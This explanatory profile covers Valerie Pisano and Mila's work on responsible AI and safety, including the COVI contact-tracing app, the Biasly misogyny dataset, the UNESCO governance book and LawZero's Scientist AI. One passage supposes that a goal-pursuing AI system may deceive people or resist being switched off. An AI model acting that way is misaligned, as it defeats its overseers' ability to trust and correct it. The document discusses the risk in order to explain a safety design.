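Carney appointed Pisano to his new National Council on Artificial Intelligence on 2 October 2026. *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists thirteen members, including Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, who works on AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Riehl, 2026) reports that others come from business and finance, including Jordan Jacobs of the investment firm Radical Ventures and John Graham, who heads CPP Investments.

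The council advises on how AI for All should develop, including how to speed up adoption, support Canadian companies and domestic computing infrastructure, make AI safer, and protect democracy. It cannot make rules, and ministers and their departments remain responsible for policy. A small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet, supports the council's members.

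The government describes the council's advice as independent, but Carney will take an active part in setting its agenda, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026). The article reports that this is at least the fourth AI advisory council the Liberal government has appointed. Direct access to the prime minister could give the members more influence than earlier councils had, but it could also make it harder for them to raise subjects he would rather avoid. Champagne's request in 2023 shows that a minister can ask an advisory council for political support as well as advice.

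Pisano also brings Mila's interests with her. BetaKit reported that Mila was negotiating new federal funding after the government gave Mila responsibility for work on open-source AI. Mila lists her as a director of LawZero, which the federal government helps to fund. Such ties are hard to avoid in a country with three national AI institutes, and they give her useful knowledge of what public money can achieve. She does not seem to have said publicly what she will advise.

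## What has Mila done on responsible AI and AI safety under her?

Under Pisano, Mila's best-documented work on the harms of AI has been in responsible AI. Its researchers designed the contact-tracing app COVI, built a dataset for detecting subtle misogyny, and produced a book on AI governance with UNESCO. Pisano's own involvement is clearest in COVI, because she co-wrote the paper about it, though no government is known to have used the app. AI safety became a visible part of Mila's work later, mostly through Bengio.

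### How COVI would have worked

Mila started work on the app in March 2020, according to The Logic, and the design came out in May in *COVI White Paper* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2020). Pisano is one of its 25 authors. The paper lists six of them as contacts for subjects such as privacy, public health and machine learning. She isn't one of the six, so her role may have been more organisational than technical.

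An ordinary contact-tracing app uses Bluetooth to record which phones have been near each other. When someone tests positive, the app alerts everyone whose phone was recently near theirs. The alert is a simple yes or no, and it often comes late because people can infect others about two and a half days before they have symptoms. COVI's designers wanted to warn people before anyone had a test result.

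Each phone would store its owner's age, sex, health conditions and symptoms, and a record of recent encounters, including how long they lasted and roughly how close they were. A model on the phone would use this information and the risk levels received from other phones to estimate how contagious the owner had been on each of the past 14 days. It would round each estimate to one of 16 levels. If the level for a past day changed substantially, the phone would send the new level to the phones of people its owner had met that day, which would then recalculate their own estimates.

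Suppose Alice spent a lot of time with Bob three days ago, and Bob now reports symptoms. His phone calculates that he was probably contagious when they met and alerts hers, which shows a recommendation to see fewer people. She gets this advice before she has symptoms and before Bob is tested. Their phones show recommendations but no risk level, because the designers feared that people would react badly to a number.

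A model normally learns from examples with known answers, but nobody knows exactly who is infected in a real epidemic. The team therefore built a simulated one, in which they knew every person's true state, and trained the predictor on that. Once volunteers began to send in real data, they planned to improve the simulator and the predictor together. If X is what a phone records and Z is what it can't observe, such as infection, the simulator gives a probability P(X, Z) and the predictor gives Q(Z|X), its estimate of the hidden facts. The team would adjust both to raise this quantity:

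$$\log P(X) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(Z|X)\,\|\,P(Z|X)\big)$$

The first term rises as the simulator fits the real data better. The second measures how far the predictor's estimate is from what the simulator implies about the hidden facts, and the total rises as that gap shrinks.

The early results came only from simulation. Among 1,000 simulated people, 60 per cent of whom used the app, COVI slowed the spread more than ordinary tracing or uniform social distancing did. The team held the total number of contacts equal across these methods, so COVI's advantage did not come merely from telling more people to stay at home. But the predictor was trained on data from the same simulator, so the test couldn't show how well it would work on real people.

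### How the designers tried to protect privacy

By default, medical answers and the record of encounters would stay on the phone. Phones would exchange only encrypted risk levels, through a chain of servers that shuffled different people's messages so that the operator could not easily tell who had met whom. The app would not use GPS and would record location only by postal area, with a median of about 20,000 residents per area.

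Users could also volunteer more detailed data, without their names, to train the model. A separate non-profit, COVI Canada, would hold this data and delete individual records within 90 days. Health authorities would receive only aggregated data, and nobody could sell the data or use it to enforce quarantine.

These protections made the predictions less accurate because the designers had deliberately hidden which encounters were with the same person. A hundred short encounters with one housemate are much less risky than a hundred with different people, if each person is equally likely to be infected. The designers added a method that used the timing and content of messages to guess which encounters were with the same person, which would recover some of the lost accuracy.

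Bengio and colleagues also acknowledged a privacy attack they couldn't prevent. A hotel with 1,000 rooms could find out which guests were infected by using only ten phones. Ten phones allow 1,024 combinations, so staff could expose each room to a different one. If a guest later tested positive, staff could identify the room from the combination of phones that received an alert, then look up the guest's name in the register. The attack works on any decentralised app of this kind, and they thought only legal and economic measures could deter it. They also conceded that COVI's graded messages carried further privacy risks, which they considered acceptable in a pandemic.

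### What critics said

The most detailed criticism came from OBVIA, a publicly funded Quebec network that studies the social effects of AI. In Langlois (2020), *Analyse sur l’application de notification de contacts COVI et commentaires de l’équipe*, OBVIA's researchers praised Mila for publishing the app's design, assessing its effects on privacy and refusing to nudge people into compliance. But they found no sign that Mila had tried the app in the field, while Switzerland was testing its own with soldiers, hospital staff and civil servants. The report includes replies from Bengio, who agreed that the simulated gains still needed a real trial.

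The researchers' main technical worry was that Bluetooth was not built to measure distance. Obstacles and the shape of a room change the strength of the signal, so the app might mistake people who were keeping well apart for close contacts. Bengio replied that a graded warning based on many uncertain measurements is safer than a yes or no based on one. That is a good answer for random errors, which tend to cancel out, but a weaker one when the same error recurs, for example between neighbours on either side of a thin wall.

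They also objected that COVI was meant both to alert individuals and to study the epidemic, and so collected more data than alerts required. Bengio said its only purpose was to predict risk, and that it needed age in particular to do so. Users could exchange alerts without sharing their medical answers with researchers. The disagreement is partly about what the app was for. Collecting age and sex is hard to justify in an app that only reports contacts, but age at least is useful for predicting infection.

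Another danger was that users would spy on each other. Someone could modify the app to record which risk level came from whom, and so track a neighbour's or colleague's risk from day to day. Langlois calls this a "Little Brother". The researchers gave the example of a journalist at the premier's daily briefing, who could follow the premier's risk for two weeks. The white paper had already acknowledged that technical measures couldn't prevent this kind of attack.

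The app would also have reached people unequally. About 23 per cent of Quebecers had no smartphone, rising to 65 per cent among people aged 75 and over, who were especially vulnerable to the virus. The researchers feared that maps of infection would stigmatise neighbourhoods. Bengio pointed out that COVI's leadership included a human rights lawyer whose job was to involve vulnerable groups. The researchers welcomed this but thought it was no substitute for consulting those groups directly.

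### Why no government adopted it

Patriquin (2020) reported on 4 June that Ottawa would not endorse COVI, Mila's COVID-19 contact-tracing app. An unnamed source told him that the government was uncomfortable with the amount of data the app would collect, and that several provinces preferred simpler apps that record only who was near whom. Mila had recently appointed two former judges, Louise Arbour and Louise Otis, to head COVI Canada. But the judges could only reassure people about how COVI would handle the data, which did not address the government's objection to how much data it would collect.

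Pisano told Patriquin, "The government has chosen another technology and we're okay with that." Mila was still talking to the Quebec government then. In July the COVI white paper added a note that the app would not be released to the public, because competing apps would split the users between them. The plan was to make the code available to other governments, but none is known to have used it.

The Quebec government announced that it would not deploy such an app for the time being, although its public consultation had found people in favour. On 6 October, as infections rose again, it approved the federal government's COVID Alert app, which used a system from Apple and Google.

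Hogue (2022) argues in *Analyse sociotechnique des applications de traçage de la COVID-19* that Apple and Google's system won partly because of how the two companies and their supporters persuaded people to judge apps, not simply because it was the best technology. People came to judge apps mainly by how well they kept data from the state, and gave less weight to fairness and to whether the apps would help contain the disease. That would help explain why COVI failed, since its main selling point was better prediction. But Mila had not shown in practice that COVI predicted better, so a cautious government had a reasonable case for choosing the simpler app.

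Besides co-writing the paper, Pisano argued publicly for COVI. In Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators unveil the name of their COVID-19 tracing application*, she called it "designed to protect privacy" and said it would help authorities lift social distancing safely. After the federal government refused the app, she and Bengio signed a joint statement, which he published on his website (Bengio, *Science and innovation in times of a pandemic*). They wrote that the project had raised "fundamental questions and important social issues" and that citizens and experts had expressed "legitimate concerns". It is one of the few texts in which they reflect together on the social risks of an AI system. They discuss privacy, human rights and how such projects should be governed.

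### Biasly and the UNESCO book

Biasly, the project on gender bias in text, took several years to produce its main result. In November 2023, Sheppard, Richter and colleagues released *Subtle Misogyny Detection and Mitigation*, which described a dataset of 10,000 short passages from the subtitles of recent American films. They chose films because the misogyny on social media is often so blatant that a model trained on it may miss the milder kind in everyday speech. They published the work as *Biasly* at a computational linguistics conference in August 2024.

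Ten annotators, five from gender studies and five from linguistics, labelled the passages, with three people reading each one. They decided whether it contained misogyny, what kind it was and how severe, on a hidden scale from 0 to 1,000. Where they could, they rewrote the passage to remove the misogyny but keep the meaning. In one example, a speaker says "Girl could you give us a second?" to a woman, and all three annotators deleted "Girl". They could not rewrite a line whose whole point was misogynistic.

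The annotators produced 2,977 rewrites. The average severity was 345 for the original misogynistic passages and 54 for the rewritten ones. This comparison probably overstates the improvement a little, because the average for the originals includes passages that nobody could rewrite.

The annotators often disagreed. Sheppard and colleagues counted a passage as misogynistic if even one of its three readers did, so that a majority could not overrule someone who had noticed something subtle. Under this rule 3,159 passages qualified, with 5,600 judgements of misogyny in total, so on average fewer than two of the three readers had judged each passage misogynistic. A model trained on these labels should miss less misogyny, but it will flag many sentences that most of the expert readers thought harmless. That may be acceptable in a writing aid that makes suggestions, but much less so in a system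 that deletes people's posts.

Mila's book with UNESCO, *Missing Links in AI Governance*, covers a much wider range of problems. Its texts came from a worldwide open call that began in 2021, according to UNESCO, so the project predates ChatGPT. One of its co-editors was Benjamin Prud'homme, then executive director of AI for Humanity at Mila, who had also worked on COVI.

The "missing links" are subjects that the editors thought the debate on AI had neglected. Mila (2023) mentions the effects of AI on Indigenous and LGBTI communities and the need to include countries of the global South in decisions about AI. Contributors also criticise biased systems, the industry's lack of transparency, and the concentration of decisions about AI in too few hands. Most of these subjects fall under responsible AI, but contributors also warn about autonomous weapons and the use of manipulated content to destabilise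 societies.

At the book's launch on 20 March 2023, Pisano said that society's choices over the next few years would have "a significant influence on the future of humanity". She hoped the book would lead to "more ethical, responsible and inclusive" technology. The pause letter became public nine days later, so these remarks are the closest thing to a statement of her views when she signed it. They show that she thought the stakes were high, but she didn't mention loss of control in them.

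Mila has since done more to advise governments directly. With CIFAR it runs AI Insights for Policymakers, which lets officials consult scientists about AI. In January 2025 it held a workshop on the design of the United Nations' planned scientific panel on AI, which led to a paper on how to keep the panel independent and useful. Mila's *AI Governance, Policy and Inclusion* describes a proposal, written with the research centre CETaS, for Britain and Canada to rely on each other's evaluations of AI systems in critical infrastructure. A three-level "traffic-light" scheme, modelled on agreements about aircraft safety, would determine when one country could accept the other's findings, though each would still make its own final decision.

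### The growth of safety work

The clearest sign of Mila's turn towards safety came on 28 March 2025, when Bengio gave up the post of scientific director to spend more time on it. He became founder and scientific advisor, kept his seat on the Scientific Council and continued to supervise dozens of graduate students. Laurent Charlin, a professor at HEC Montréal, became interim director. Bengio said in the announcement that AI had reached "a critical point". In her statement for Mila, Pisano thanked him for his "vision and exceptional leadership" and looked forward to an "exciting next step" for AI research in Quebec and Canada. She did not mention safety, his reason for leaving the post. This was another occasion on which she talked about the institute when he had raised the danger of AI, but it was a polite farewell, so not much should be read into it.

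While Charlin was interim director, Mila's *Leadership Team* listed Prud'homme, one of Pisano's senior managers, as vice president for policy, safety and global affairs. This gave safety a place on the executive committee, but as one of three subjects in one vice president's job. Five other vice presidents covered areas such as talent, strategy, and AI solutions and technology.

The most ambitious safety project to come out of Mila is Scientist AI, a system planned by LawZero that would answer questions but not act. A system that pursues a goal may have reason to deceive people or resist being switched off if doing so would help it succeed, but one that only explains and predicts should have no such reason. COVI is a very simple example of the idea, because its model only estimated a risk and people decided what to do about it.

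The plan has at least two difficulties. Nobody has yet shown that a very capable system can be trained to explain the world without developing goals of its own. Even if LawZero succeeds, other companies can still build systems that act, and people can use truthful answers to do harm. Scientist AI would be most useful if it could also help people check what those systems were about to do.

Her biography on LawZero's website, *Valerie Pisano*, contains no statement from her about the project's aims. She sits on LawZero's board and, according to Mila, on the boards of Chartwell, which runs retirement homes, and the gas distributor Énergir. Directors oversee an organisation's management and finances, which suits her experience. Her seat at LawZero shows that she is willing to help a safety organisation succeed, and it is stronger evidence of support than a signature on a letter. It doesn't show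 that she shares Bengio's view of how likely a catastrophe is.

It is unclear how much of Mila's money or staff goes to safety. Even if all of Bengio's dozens of students worked on it, they would be a small fraction of the institute's student researchers, although other professors may work on safety too. LawZero is a separate organisation, so its growth is weak evidence of what Mila spends on safety. Mila's policy work remains broad. Besides the papers on the UN panel and on evaluations, it has worked on gender equality in AI, human rights and the use of cultural data. When Canada held the G7 presidency in 2025, the federal industry department asked Mila and the other two national institutes for a report on how to get small businesses to adopt AI.
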